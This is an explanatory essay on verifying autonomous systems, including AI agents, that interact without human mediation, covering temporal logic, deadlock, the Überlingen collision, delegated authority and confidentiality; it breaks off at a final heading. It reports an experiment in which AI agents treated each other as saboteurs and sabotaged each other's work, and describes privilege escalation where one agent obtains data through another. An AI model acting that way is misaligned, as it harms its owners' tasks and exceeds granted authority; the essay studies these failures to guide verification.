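# Verifying autonomous systems that interact without human mediation

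## Verification and autonomy: the basic ideas

Verification means establishing whether a system meets its stated requirements. Engineers have long done it for aircraft controls, railway software and computer chips. Autonomous systems are harder to verify because people tell them what to achieve and they decide how, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Examples include driverless cars, drones, satellites, some farm machines and software agents that run on language models. Verification is harder still when several of these systems, often with different owners, interact and no person approves, interprets or stops what they do. Guarantees about each system on its own then do not establish how they will behave together.

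### Comparing a system with its requirements

Every approach to verification involves requirements, models, and methods that test one against the other, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a consensus paper from a working group of the engineering society IEEE.

Requirements state what the system must and must not do. In one of the paper's examples, a car should have fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Nobody can check this directly before release, because collecting enough hours would mean keeping an unverified car on the road for years. Engineers instead work out what the sensors, the brakes and the control software must each achieve for the whole car to meet the target, and must then show that this breakdown is correct. A model is a simplified description of the system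 and its surroundings that includes only what is relevant to the requirement.

Validation, unlike verification, means checking whether the requirements are the right ones. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) give the example of an air traffic control system that must keep the airspace free of conflicts. The system could meet this requirement by grounding every aircraft. It would then pass verification, and people would notice the problem only if they considered what the airspace is for. Fisher and colleagues fix this by adding a requirement that the system grant take-off requests within a reasonable time.

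The methods differ mainly in how much of a system's behaviour they cover. In a proof, a person sets out a chain of logical steps from a description of the system to the requirement, and a program checks each step. A proof can cover infinitely many cases, but when an attempt fails the user has to work out why, and Fisher and colleagues judged in 2020 that this method demanded more experience than any other. In model checking, a program searches every state that a model of the system can reach for a violation of the requirement. It needs no guidance while it runs, and if it finds a violation it prints the steps that lead there. The result applies to the system itself only as far as the model represents it accurately.

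Testing means running the system, or a simulation of it, on chosen cases and judging each result. It suits systems too large or too opaque for the first two methods and finds many faults, but it cannot show that none are left. Runtime monitoring uses a program to compare the system's behaviour with the requirement while the system is running. It checks the system in its real surroundings rather than in a model of them, but it covers only the run in progress. It is no use for failures that must not happen even once, since it detects them only as they occur or afterwards. Fisher and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough to certify an autonomous system.

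### What makes a system autonomous

Autonomy has no universal definition, but Leahy and colleagues find some consensus on three characteristics: the system makes independent decisions to reach its goals, people intervene only to a limited extent, and the surroundings are complex and unpredictable. A robot on an assembly line may have the first two, and its software may be quite clever. But the factory controls what the robot can encounter so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions, so Leahy and colleagues call it automated, not autonomous. Autonomy doesn't depend on intelligence, so even a very simple machine can count as autonomous if it makes its own choices in surroundings that are complex and unpredictable enough.

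Autonomy also comes in degrees. Fisher and colleagues use a scale adapted from one for road vehicles. At the lowest level, an operator does everything, and at the highest, the system never needs anyone. In between are systems whose operator may look away but must take over on request. Fisher and colleagues distinguish this level of autonomy from its scope. A robot vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids furniture has a narrower scope than one that also chooses when to clean. A wider scope may add tasks that the machine cannot do without help.

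Engineers usually check requirements against a model, but they cannot model parts of a system's environment that they do not know about. Leahy and colleagues call these gaps "unknown unknowns" and expect them wherever a system works in a setting that differs from the one its designers had in mind, or changes that setting by its own actions. The system's decisions are also difficult to verify. For ordinary software, it is usually enough to know what the program does and when, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argue in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that for autonomous software one often needs to know why as well. For example, a car that speeds because it has misread the limit needs a different repair from one that speeds to avoid a crash.

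An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that runs in a loop. The model plans a step, takes an action such as calling a software tool, receives the result as an observation, and repeats until the task is done. Nobody can tell by inspecting the model which action it will choose, so some verification tools assume it may choose any available action and check whether the requirement holds in every case. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, that existing verifiers can handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions in a bounded setting such as customer service, but not the plans of 50 to 500 actions or more that are normal in software engineering.

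The same review places the main bottleneck earlier, at the requirements. On one 2025 benchmark, language models translated plain-language planning problems into a formal planning language. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the original meaning, although far more were valid code. Newer models may well do better. A translation can look right and run but still misstate the requirements, which can lead to a correct proof of the wrong property.

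### A robot with four states

Formal requirements are statements about how a system changes over time. A state is a snapshot of everything in the model at one moment. An AI agent's state might include the task so far, the agent's memory and the tools it has called. A trace is a sequence of states, each following from the one before, that describes one possible run of the system.

Suppose that a robot carries crates across a farmyard from its charging dock. It stops when something blocks the lane. A very small model has four states:

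| State | What can come next |
|---|---|
| docked | driving |
| driving | docked, waiting |
| waiting | waiting, driving, flat |
| flat (battery empty) | flat |

The usual language for requirements on such a model is temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to ordinary logic. Two of them do most of the work. "Always", written G, means that something holds in every state of the trace from now on. "Eventually", written F, means that it holds in this state or some later one. The farmer might want two things from the robot:

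- G ¬flat: always, the battery is not empty.
- G (driving → F docked): always, if the robot is driving, then it eventually gets back to the dock.

A model checker tests the first requirement by following every path from the starting state. The robot starts docked. After one step it can only be driving. After two it can be docked or waiting, and after three it can be driving, waiting or flat. The flat state breaks the requirement, so the checker stops and prints the path that led there, called a counterexample: docked, driving, waiting, flat. *Turing Lecture*, an account of the field by its founders Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, reports that some people use model checking only for these counterexamples because they are so helpful in finding faults.

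Here the trace shows the engineers that a waiting robot drains its battery. Suppose they fit a switch that cuts the power while it waits, and delete the model's step from waiting to flat. The checker now reaches three states, finds no others, and reports that the first requirement holds. This result applies only to the model, which has no step for a battery running out on a long drive, though a real one still might.

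The second requirement still fails, because a trace can go on for ever without reaching the dock. No finite wait is enough to show this failure, since a robot that has waited for an hour may still get home. In a finite model, an endless trace has to repeat some state, so the checker can look for a loop. Teaching slides from TU Graz (2023) describe the resulting counterexample as a lasso, meaning a path that leads into a loop. This model has two loops that avoid the dock, one where the robot waits for ever and one where it alternates for ever between driving and waiting.

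In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) named the two kinds of requirement. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both formally. In their definitions, a run is an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated if the run ends, and a property is a set of such sequences. A system has the property if all its possible runs belong to the set.

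A property P is then a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. For example, once the robot's battery has gone flat, nothing that follows can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, however bad, has at least one continuation that lies in P. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For instance, "the battery stays charged until the robot is back at the dock" combines the safety property that the battery is never empty before the robot docks with the liveness property that the robot eventually docks.

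A monitor that has watched a system for a finite time can detect a violation of a safety property, but never of a pure liveness property. Engineers often avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "Back within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a monitor can detect the violation once ten minutes have passed. For AI agents, whose plans have a last step, Dantas and colleagues use temporal logic for finite traces, in which "eventually" means before the plan ends.

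### Interaction, and what a proof takes for granted

Two systems interact when the actions of one change what the other can or ought to do. They may share a space, as two robots do in a farmyard lane, or a resource, such as a charging point or a file. Systems that share a space or resource don't need to communicate, and may not even be aware of each other. Systems may also send each other messages, or make an agreement, for example that one will deliver goods and the other will pay, which creates duties that outlast the exchange. Leahy and colleagues expected autonomous systems soon to be "deciding whether and how to interact with one another", and therefore counted them among the future users of verification results.

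Even very simple programs that are each correct alone can fail when they run together. Grabmayer and Tuosto, in *Introduction to Model Checking*, use three programs that share a number x, which is supposed to stay between 0 and 200. The first adds 1 if x is below 200. The second subtracts 1 if x is above 0. The third sets x to 0 if it equals 200. Each program keeps x in range when it runs alone. But suppose x is 200 and the second program checks that x is above 0. Before it can subtract, the third program sets x to 0. The second program then relies on its outdated check and subtracts 1, which makes x −1.

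Lamport's method of proof addresses this problem. He first shows that each program, taken alone, preserves the facts on which its own proof relies. Then he shows that no step of any other program can make those facts false. The three programs would fail this second part, which also requires whoever writes the proof to have access to all the programs. One can expect such access within a single company's product, but seldom between machines from different makers.

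The number of states is a further obstacle. As Clarke and colleagues explain, n systems with m states each can have up to mⁿ combined states. Two of the farmyard robots have at most 16 combined states, but ten can have 1,048,576 and twenty can have more than a trillion. A checker that lists states one by one can manage only about a million. Later techniques handle whole sets of states at once and can check much larger systems, but this growth remains the central problem of the method.

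So a proof about one system usually replaces everything around it with a simpler assumption. The farmyard robot's second requirement, for example, fails because the model allows the lane to stay blocked forever. Assuming that every obstacle eventually moves removes only the first of the two loops, since the lane could still clear and block again endlessly. The engineers have to assume that at some point the lane stays clear for long enough. That may be reasonable if the obstacles are cows. But if the obstacle is a second robot with the same program, coming the other way, each robot waits for the other and the assumption is false, although neither robot has changed.

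A proof can assume less about a system's surroundings, but it then establishes less. Fisher, Dennis and Webster check the decision-making part of a system against every combination of inputs it could receive, so they need hardly any model of the world. They could not prove that a satellite always stays on its path, which would require an impossibly strong assumption about its surroundings, but they did prove that whenever it believes it has left the path, it forms the intention to return. Failed attempts at such proofs exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere that arrived while the satellite was still recovering could leave it trying to reach two positions at once.

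Verifying two systems together requires more assumptions. In another example, one robot searches rubble for survivors and a second robot lifts the rubble away. Fisher, Dennis and Webster prove that once the lifter is told about a trapped person, it will eventually believe that the person is free. The proof assumes that whenever the lifter tries to free someone, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear. Concluding that the robots work as a team also requires assuming that messages between them arrive. The result covers only what the lifter believes, and whether those beliefs are correct depends on its sensors, which must be analysed separately.

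Their third example is an unmanned aircraft that must follow the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on each turn right. They verified that whenever the decision-making program believes something is approaching head-on, it also believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. But the rule separates two aircraft only if both obey it. If one turns right and the other left, they swerve to the same side. The proof covers only one of the two turns, so the other must be assumed. When a licensed pilot is flying the other aircraft, training and a common rule book support that assumption. When the other aircraft is also autonomous, the assumption is about a program that someone else wrote and that makes its own decisions.

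## What human mediators do, and what changes without them

When two machines interact, a person usually mediates by selecting, approving, interpreting, arbitrating or stopping what happens between them. The mediator may be a farmer who buys a baler to go with a tractor, an engineer who tests the pair, or an air traffic controller who keeps two aircraft apart. Proofs about either machine often depend on this work, although it seldom appears in them.

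### Five jobs

A baler is a machine that a tractor pulls across a field to press hay into bales. Under a common communication standard, a baler from one manufacturer can control the speed and steering of a tractor from another. Each manufacturer has assessed the safety of its own product, but neither assessment covers the two machines working together.

The farmer's first job is to choose the baler, which limits what the tractor will have to deal with. The tractor's engineers can therefore assume a suitable implement in working order. If the tractor hired its own implements, they would have to show either that it stays safe with every machine it could pick, or that it only ever picks machines with which it stays safe. People also choose by reputation, and can go to court if they choose badly. AI agents have no equivalent yet, according to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*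 (2026), a report on experiments by researchers at the AI company Anthropic.

Next, somebody checks that the two machines are compatible. Manufacturers do this pair by pair, which soon becomes impractical because fifty tractors and two hundred implements make 10,000 pairs. If nobody does it, the machines must establish that each one guarantees whatever the other assumes. For example, if the tractor is stable only when no implement makes it brake too hard, the baler must guarantee that it never will, in the same units and under the same conditions.

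People also clarify meaning, often without noticing. If the baler signals "ready" when its chamber is empty, but the tractor's software interprets this as the tailgate being shut, a driver can look back and check. Instructions in plain language leave even more unsaid. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which any sensible person would take to imply a size and a budget. Without a person to clarify, engineers must show that both machines interpret each message the same way, or that a misunderstanding cannot lead to a violation of the requirements.

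Human mediators also settle conflicts. When two harvesters need the same gateway, a driver waves one of them through. Anthropic set up a conflict without a mediator by telling three AI agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon treated each other as saboteurs and began sabotaging each other's work. Some later agreed on a truce, and in many of these cases they asked for a human to intervene. Without a mediator, engineers have to show that every conflict ends within a set time, which a monitor can check, and that the outcome is acceptable to each system's owner. The second is harder to show because owners rarely write down which compromises they would accept. Leahy and colleagues point out that people expect human decision-makers to do what is reasonable, but find it very difficult to turn "reasonable"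 into requirements for a machine.

The mediator's last job is to stop the interaction. A monitor can do part of this by detecting that something is wrong, but engineers must specify and verify the response separately. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car with weakened brakes, which could brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions, or stop altogether. When two machines interact, engineers must also show that either one can withdraw safely at any point. For example, a baler that shuts down while the tractor is still pulling it may do more damage than one that keeps working.

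### Results that a machine can use

A machine that takes over these jobs needs information about its counterparty. This is why Leahy and colleagues expect autonomous systems, as well as developers, regulators, insurers, users and bystanders, to use verification results.

Developers once showed that a system was safe mainly by following a general standard. Many now write a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that their particular system is safe. Leahy and colleagues conclude that no single way of presenting this argument suits every audience, and they want developers to be able to express it in several forms. A user, for example, may want to understand how the system behaves without the detail that a developer needs.

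They don't specify the form for machines, but the five jobs suggest some of what it must contain. A farmer who reads that a baler is safe "on normal ground" can look at the field, but a machine needs a condition it can measure, such as a maximum slope. It also needs to evaluate the guarantee and its conditions in the time available, which may be a few seconds when two vehicles meet. Conditional safety certificates are one such format. Experts issue them in advance, and machines evaluate them during operation.

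The information must also be up to date. A system that learns, or that moves to a new setting, may no longer match the version that its engineers verified. Leahy and colleagues argue that such a system should assess how much the change has weakened its verification, and warn its users if it has become less reliable. A counterparty that relies on that verification would need the same warning. Leahy and colleagues also consider systems that would update their own verification by running new tests or simulations, but somebody would have to verify the part that does the updating.

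### The argument in four steps

The case that removing mediators changes what engineers must verify runs as follows:

1. Every verification result about an autonomous system rests on assumptions about its surroundings.
2. Where the surroundings include other machines, people keep some of these assumptions true.
3. If people stop doing so, those assumptions may fail.
4. For each such assumption, engineers must therefore prove that it still holds, have the system check it during operation, or give it up and accept a weaker result.

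The assumptions in the first step come from the engineers' model and, usually, from a model the system itself uses to guide its decisions. Leahy and colleagues say it is unclear how to verify that the system's model matches the world.

The farmyard robot illustrates the other steps. If two robots meet head-on and there are people on the farm, somebody will move one of them. The assumption that the lane will at some point stay clear for long enough is therefore plausible, but it may fail on a farm without people.

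To prove the assumption, the engineers need a rule about which robot backs up and evidence that both robots follow it. This is easy if one company makes both. To check the assumption during operation, they could have each robot time the blockage and turn back after five minutes. This might not be enough, since two identical robots could repeatedly turn back and return at the same time. If the engineers drop the assumption, they can still prove that the robot returns whenever the lane stays clear for long enough, but that is little use to a farmer whose robots are blocking each other.

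### Machines that already interact directly

One could object that machines have interacted without people for decades. Computers exchange data through network protocols, and airliners carry equipment that coordinates how they avoid each other. If these systems are safe, human mediators may matter less than the argument suggests.

The aircraft equipment is the closer comparison. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from BFU, the German bureau that investigates air accidents, explains how it works. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to track each aircraft and recalculates the time until closest approach every second. Above about 20,000 feet, it warns the pilots of a possible conflict 48 seconds ahead. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory"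 at 35 seconds, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two devices coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

People did most of the mediators' work in advance, though no person mediates between the two devices. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the standards for such equipment. The American TCAS and the system that followed ICAO's standards developed in parallel and were at first incompatible, so engineers had to produce a new version of TCAS. Under ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a newer system, ACAS X, can serve as an alternative to TCAS but must remain fully interoperable with it.

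TCAS also does not choose which aircraft it coordinates with. It responds to any aircraft that has a working transponder and comes too close, and the only thing to settle is which one climbs and which descends. Network protocols are similar, in that people agree on the rules for messages, and usually a person, or a program that a person has configured, determines which computer to contact.

These examples show that machines can interact without a mediator present if people have settled the terms and the kind of partner beforehand. The argument still applies where machines settle these things themselves. TCAS also relies on the pilots to carry out the manoeuvre.

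### The collision at Überlingen

A second objection is that people can make matters worse. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at about 36,000 feet.

A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. He was also moving between two workstations to guide a third aircraft towards its landing while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had shut off the visual conflict warning on his radar screens and his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe received a warning of the conflict about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone him.

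Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as the controller finished speaking, TCAS advised the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb. The Boeing's crew complied, but the Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend. A pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the advisory to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

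The controller then repeated his instruction and mentioned other traffic on the Tupolev's right, when the Boeing was on its left. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but the third aircraft called at the same time and the controller missed the report. Both aircraft kept descending at almost the same rate and collided at 34,890 feet near Überlingen. All 71 people on board died.

TCAS could reverse its advisories during an encounter, but only under certain conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet, and this encounter did not meet them. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated a modification developed before the accident. They found that it would have reversed the advisories and separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advisory.

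Eurocontrol's simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Together, the advisories and the instruction led both aircraft to descend, and they collided. Similarly, the three programs that shared a number each worked alone but failed in combination.

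There was no clear common rule on which instruction had priority. The Tupolev's operations manual described lookout by the crew and obedience to controllers as the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. ICAO's procedures left pilots full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict. There was a clear warning against manoeuvring contrary to an advisory, but it was in a volume of mainly technical specifications. The controller did not know that TCAS had issued any advisories. ICAO notes in its procedures that controllers learn of an advisory only if a pilot reports it, and may therefore contradict it unknowingly.

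BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller says, and that ICAO have equipment developed to send the advisories to controllers automatically. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to follow TCAS unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025) also describes TCAS as having priority over controllers. But a rule does not guarantee compliance. The journalist Learmount describes a later near miss in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 followed a controller's instruction to climb despite an advisory to descend. The 767 passed within 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally of an Airbus whose pilot had correctly followed an advisory to climb.

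So mediators can break assumptions as well as keep them true. The guarantee that TCAS separates two aircraft depends on both crews following its advisories, and at Überlingen the controller's instruction led one crew to do the opposite. Removing people can therefore make some assumptions easier to establish. ACAS Xu, a version of the equipment for uncrewed aircraft, can respond to advisories automatically, which removes the risk that a pilot will follow someone else's instruction instead.

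The argument still holds with this correction. Engineers must account for every assumption that the mediator affected, for better or worse. Autonomous systems may also receive conflicting instructions, for example from an owner and from a machine that coordinates traffic. They too will need a rule for which instruction takes priority, and somebody must verify that they all apply the same rule.

### How open the system is

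How much of the mediators' work falls to the machines depends partly on whether anyone is responsible for the whole. In a conventional product, this is the integrator, usually the company that assembles the parts and answers for the safety of the result. Safety engineers distinguish three degrees of openness:

| Degree of openness | Who answers for the whole | What people know in advance | Example |
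|---|---|---|---|
| Closed system | The integrator | All the parts and configurations | A tractor by itself |
| Open system in a closed ecosystem | Nobody | The common rules and kinds of interaction, but not which machines will meet | Tractors and implements of different makes |
| Open system in an open ecosystem | Nobody | Neither the kinds of interaction nor the partners | Machines from different industries that cooperate ad hoc |

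It also matters whether the machines connect before they start work or while they are working. A tractor and a baler can connect while parked, which leaves time for a safety analysis and for manual checks by the farmer, who doesn't need to be a safety expert. Cars that agree among themselves who goes first as they approach a crossroads have to complete any checks within a strict time limit, and no person can step in.

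Doing without an integrator is easiest in a closed ecosystem where machines connect before they start work. The farm machinery industry, for example, can analyse in advance what might go wrong between tractors and implements in general, and agree on the conditions for safety. A particular tractor and implement then only have to check whether they meet those conditions. The aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS also belongs to a closed ecosystem, but its encounters arise in flight, so the devices have to coordinate within seconds.

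In an open ecosystem, the lack of an integrator matters most, because nobody has analysed the hazards of the interaction and the machines have no agreed conditions to check. They would have to work out for themselves what could go wrong, which takes experience and imagination, and which engineers prefer to do before release. AI agents that find each other online and negotiate over whatever tasks their owners have given them come close to this case.

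## What has to be shown about an interaction

Some requirements, such as safety and progress, apply to an interaction as a whole and not to either system alone. A small example shows how a rule can ensure safety but prevent progress.

### Two robots in a corridor

A hospital corridor is wide enough for only one delivery robot. At each end is a bay where a robot can wait without blocking the way. Two robots use the corridor, and both follow the rule "wait if another robot is present", meaning in the corridor or in a bay. Each robot is either away (elsewhere in the building), waiting (in a bay) or inside (in the corridor), which gives nine joint states. The robots are identical, so six rows describe them all:

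| One robot | The other robot | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| away | away | either robot arrives at a bay |
| waiting | away | the waiting robot enters, or the other arrives |
| inside | away | the robot inside leaves, or the other arrives |
| inside | waiting | the robot inside leaves |
| waiting | waiting | nothing |
| inside | inside | no path leads here |

The safety requirement, G ¬(both inside), holds because a robot enters only while the other is away, and a returning robot has to stop in a bay until the corridor is empty. It holds even if both robots act at the same instant, provided each always detects the other.

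The progress requirement, G (waiting → F inside) for each robot, fails. If the second robot arrives before the first has entered, both wait forever. This is a deadlock, a joint state that no party can leave. Neither robot has broken its rule, and each would get through alone. A robot whose sensor reports only "another robot is present" cannot detect the deadlock from its own records, because the other robot might be about to leave.

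Alpern and Schneider classify freedom from deadlock as a safety property, because a deadlock is a bad event that happens at an identifiable moment. Freedom from starvation, which means that each party keeps making progress, is a liveness property. Engineers need both, because the first doesn't guarantee the second. The two robots in the farmyard, for example, might keep setting off and backing off at the same time. They would not be deadlocked, because they would always have a next move, but neither would ever pass.

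The robots can break the tie by chance, with each waiting robot tossing a fair coin in each round to decide whether to set off. If only one sets off, it passes, and if both do, both back off. Exactly one sets off in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so the probability that one passes is 1/2 per round, and the probability that they are still stuck after k rounds is (1/2)ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds. The model also contains an endless run in which the coins match every time, so a checker that considers every trace will still report a violation. The engineers have to change the requirement, for example to "within ten rounds in at least 99.9% of meetings".

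This repair rests on several assumptions about the other robot:

- It backs off in time. Both robots may now enter the corridor at once, so the earlier safety proof no longer applies. The engineers need a new requirement, such as "never less than a metre apart", and the other robot's brakes become part of the proof.
- It counts rounds in the same way.
- Its choices are independent of this robot's coin. Two identical robots that start their random number generators from the same value will make the same choice every time and never pass.

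The other robot's coin need not be fair. Whatever the other robot does, this one does the opposite half the time, so the probability of passing stays at 1/2. But a robot that always sets off will always go first, which gives its owner a reason to program it that way. If both owners do so, the robots are stuck again.

AI agents get stuck in much the same way. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) places five copies of a model around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. When all five acted at once and could not communicate, the failure rate ranged from 25% of runs (GPT-5.2) to 90% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), compared with 13% for agents that acted at random. These failures include standoffs that an agent could have ended by putting down its fork. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs even when the agents took turns, because it waited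 too often.

Gemini's failures disappeared when agents were prompted to wait a turn or two at random, or when even-numbered agents were prompted to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first. Three rounds of messages before each move also helped, but one round barely did. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides the outcome. But their evidence comes from a single model, and the five models they tested, all since superseded, differed widely under the same protocol.

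### Eight properties

The table adds six properties to these two. Its last column shows whether judging if a property holds requires one party's trace, the joint trace (which combines the states of all parties step by step), or several possible traces.

| Property | What must hold | What a check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety | No forbidden joint state ever occurs | Joint trace |
| Progress | The parties never deadlock, and each one that waits eventually gets its turn | Joint trace |
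| Conformity to the protocol | Each message is one that the protocol allows its sender at that point | One party's trace, for that party's messages |
| Agreement about what was agreed | Once the relevant messages have arrived, whatever one party expects from the other, the other accepts that it owes | Joint trace |
| Limits of delegated authority | Each action is within the rights of whoever asked for it, however many agents passed the request on | Joint trace |
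| Safe withdrawal | After either party withdraws, no forbidden state follows, and all duties are settled within a set time | Joint trace; several traces to show that withdrawal is always possible |
| Effects on third parties | The interaction puts no outsider in a forbidden state | Joint trace that includes the outsider; several traces for averages |
| Confidentiality | Runs that differ only in one party's secret look the same to the other party | Several traces |

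### Following the protocol

Suppose a protocol lets a buyer pay only after the seller has accepted the order. A buyer's agent that pays before then violates the protocol, and the agent's own record of messages is enough to prove this.

*FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) measured conformity by writing a protocol as a small state machine and comparing an AI agent's trace with it. The protocol had three states, for a kindergarten maths tutor, and was described at four levels of detail. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored a perfect 1.00 at the three more detailed levels. ChatGPT-5 scored 0.90 at the third level but only 0.39 at the fourth, the most detailed, so describing a protocol in more detail can make an agent follow it less closely. These results cover only one simple protocol and an older generation of models. For negotiations between AI agents, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes checking each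 message against the rules as it is sent. This takes much less computation than exploring every possible state but, like all runtime monitoring, covers only the run in progress.

Two parties can each conform and still fail together, as the corridor robots do. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) avoids this by having a designer draw the whole conversation as one chart, from which a program derives each agent's part. The message exchange then cannot deadlock, but the agents may still send each other wrong answers. Somebody also has to draw the chart for everyone, which is easier inside one company than between strangers.

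An intruder can also interfere with messages and still leave the two parties' records matching. Security researchers usually require the parties to agree on certain values, such as a price or a key. *Injective synchronisation* defines a stricter requirement, that every message travels exactly as the protocol prescribes. Checking this requirement detects attacks in which an intruder obtains a reply early and uses it later.

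Ordinary temporal logic describes states, which makes requirements about messages awkward to write. Abd Alrahman and Piterman (2021), in *Modelling and Verification of Reconfigurable Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the logic to describe messages and their intended receivers. In their example, a production line recruits robots by broadcasting to certain types. It can send the order to assemble only when the whole team is ready to receive it.

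### Duties, authority and withdrawal

A bookseller's agent offers Alice's agent a book for $12. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, write this promise as C(bookseller, Alice, $12, book), which means that if Alice pays $12, the bookseller will deliver the book. They call two parties aligned if, whenever one infers that the other owes it something, the other infers this too. A party may also infer that it owes something the other doesn't expect, since this causes no dispute.

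Suppose that Alice pays just as the bookseller cancels the offer, and the two messages cross. According to Alice's records, she paid while the offer stood, but according to the bookseller's, her payment came too late. Both followed the protocol and understood every message, so the disagreement appears only when someone compares the two records.

Chopra and Singh had the parties agree in advance whether payment or cancellation takes priority. The party whose action is overridden then sends a message to bring the records back into line. But the rules combined all promises between the same two parties, so undoing one purchase could also wipe out unrelated ones. To avoid this serious side effect, their later paper, *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (2015), puts each purchase in its own transaction. A cancellation ends every promise in that transaction, and none of them can be revived. Both parties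 then agree that nothing is owed, but Alice is still $12 short. Her right to a refund would have to belong to a separate transaction that survives the cancellation.

Verification must also show that agents stay within their authority. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines access control as the requirement that whoever requests an operation has the rights it needs at that moment. But an agent without access to a customer database can ask a second agent, which has access, for a harmless-sounding report. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) calls this privilege escalation. The second agent's trace shows it using its own rights, so detecting the violation requires following the request back to its origin. Requiring everyone in the chain to hold every right would be too strict, because a bank's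 agent has to write to a ledger that customers can't modify. The requirement must specify what each party may ask for, as well as what each may do.

Delegation can also prevent progress. If one agent passes a task to a second, which passes it back, both may have delegated correctly, but nobody does the work. Allegrini and colleagues define 30 properties for systems of AI agents, including one that requires every delegated task to eventually produce a result. They build these properties around a host agent that divides up the work and tracks it. Agents that meet as strangers have no such host, so whether a result arrives depends on both agents, and neither owner controls both.

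Withdrawal also has physical effects. A robot that shuts down halfway along the corridor because its battery is low has withdrawn from the interaction, but it leaves the other robot waiting indefinitely. One joint trace is enough to judge a withdrawal that took place. Showing that a party could always have withdrawn is harder, because every point of every run must have a possible continuation that leads to a safe exit. Successful runs in which nobody tried to leave are no evidence of that, however many there are.

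A third party affected by an interaction may not appear in either participant's records. If the two robots back off into the path of a nurse pushing a bed, their traces may still show a successful meeting. Someone must include the nurse in the model or observe her during operation. Some harms can be identified only across multiple runs. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on average response time over all runs. A hospital could likewise require that robots delay staff by no more than five seconds on average, and no single delay would prove a violation.

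### Why confidentiality needs several traces

A buyer's agent has a secret spending limit and always opens by offering half of it. With a limit of $150 it offers $75, and with a limit of $200 it offers $100. Either offer is ordinary on its own. The agent leaks its limit because the offer changes with the limit, so a seller who knows the habit can double the offer to find the limit.

No list of permitted traces can exclude this agent without also excluding harmless ones. An agent that always offers $75 reveals nothing, and neither does one that always offers $100, so the list must permit both offers at either limit. But then it permits both of the leaky agent's traces. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of a system's traces a hyperproperty, and they found that every information-flow policy they examined was one.

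Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes one strict version as follows:

∀π. ∀π′. (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

Here π and π′ are any two traces, l is the input the observer may know, and o is the output the observer sees. If the known inputs match, the outputs must always match, whatever the secret is. In the terms of *Hypercontracts* (2021), refuting such a requirement takes at least two traces. A model checker can search for violating traces by comparing pairs of runs. Finkbeiner reports that requirements on all pairs take comparatively little computation to check, whereas those of the form "for every run there is another run such that" take much more.

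Looser versions can also fail after an apparently harmless update. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An update then makes the program always output the secret bit. The updated program does nothing that the original could not have done, so every requirement on single traces still holds, but it reveals the secret. The strict version above avoids this problem because it would have rejected the original program too.

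A buyer can't keep its limit completely secret in a negotiation. If it accepts $120, the seller learns that the limit is at least $120. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) covers policies that allow deliberate release of information, or leakage at a restricted rate. A workable policy for the buyer might be that two runs with different limits must look the same to the seller if the seller names the same prices and both limits lead to the same answers. An AI agent may word its offers differently each time even when nothing has changed. Testers then have to compare how often each response occurs, which takes many runs at each limit.

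### Whose requirements count

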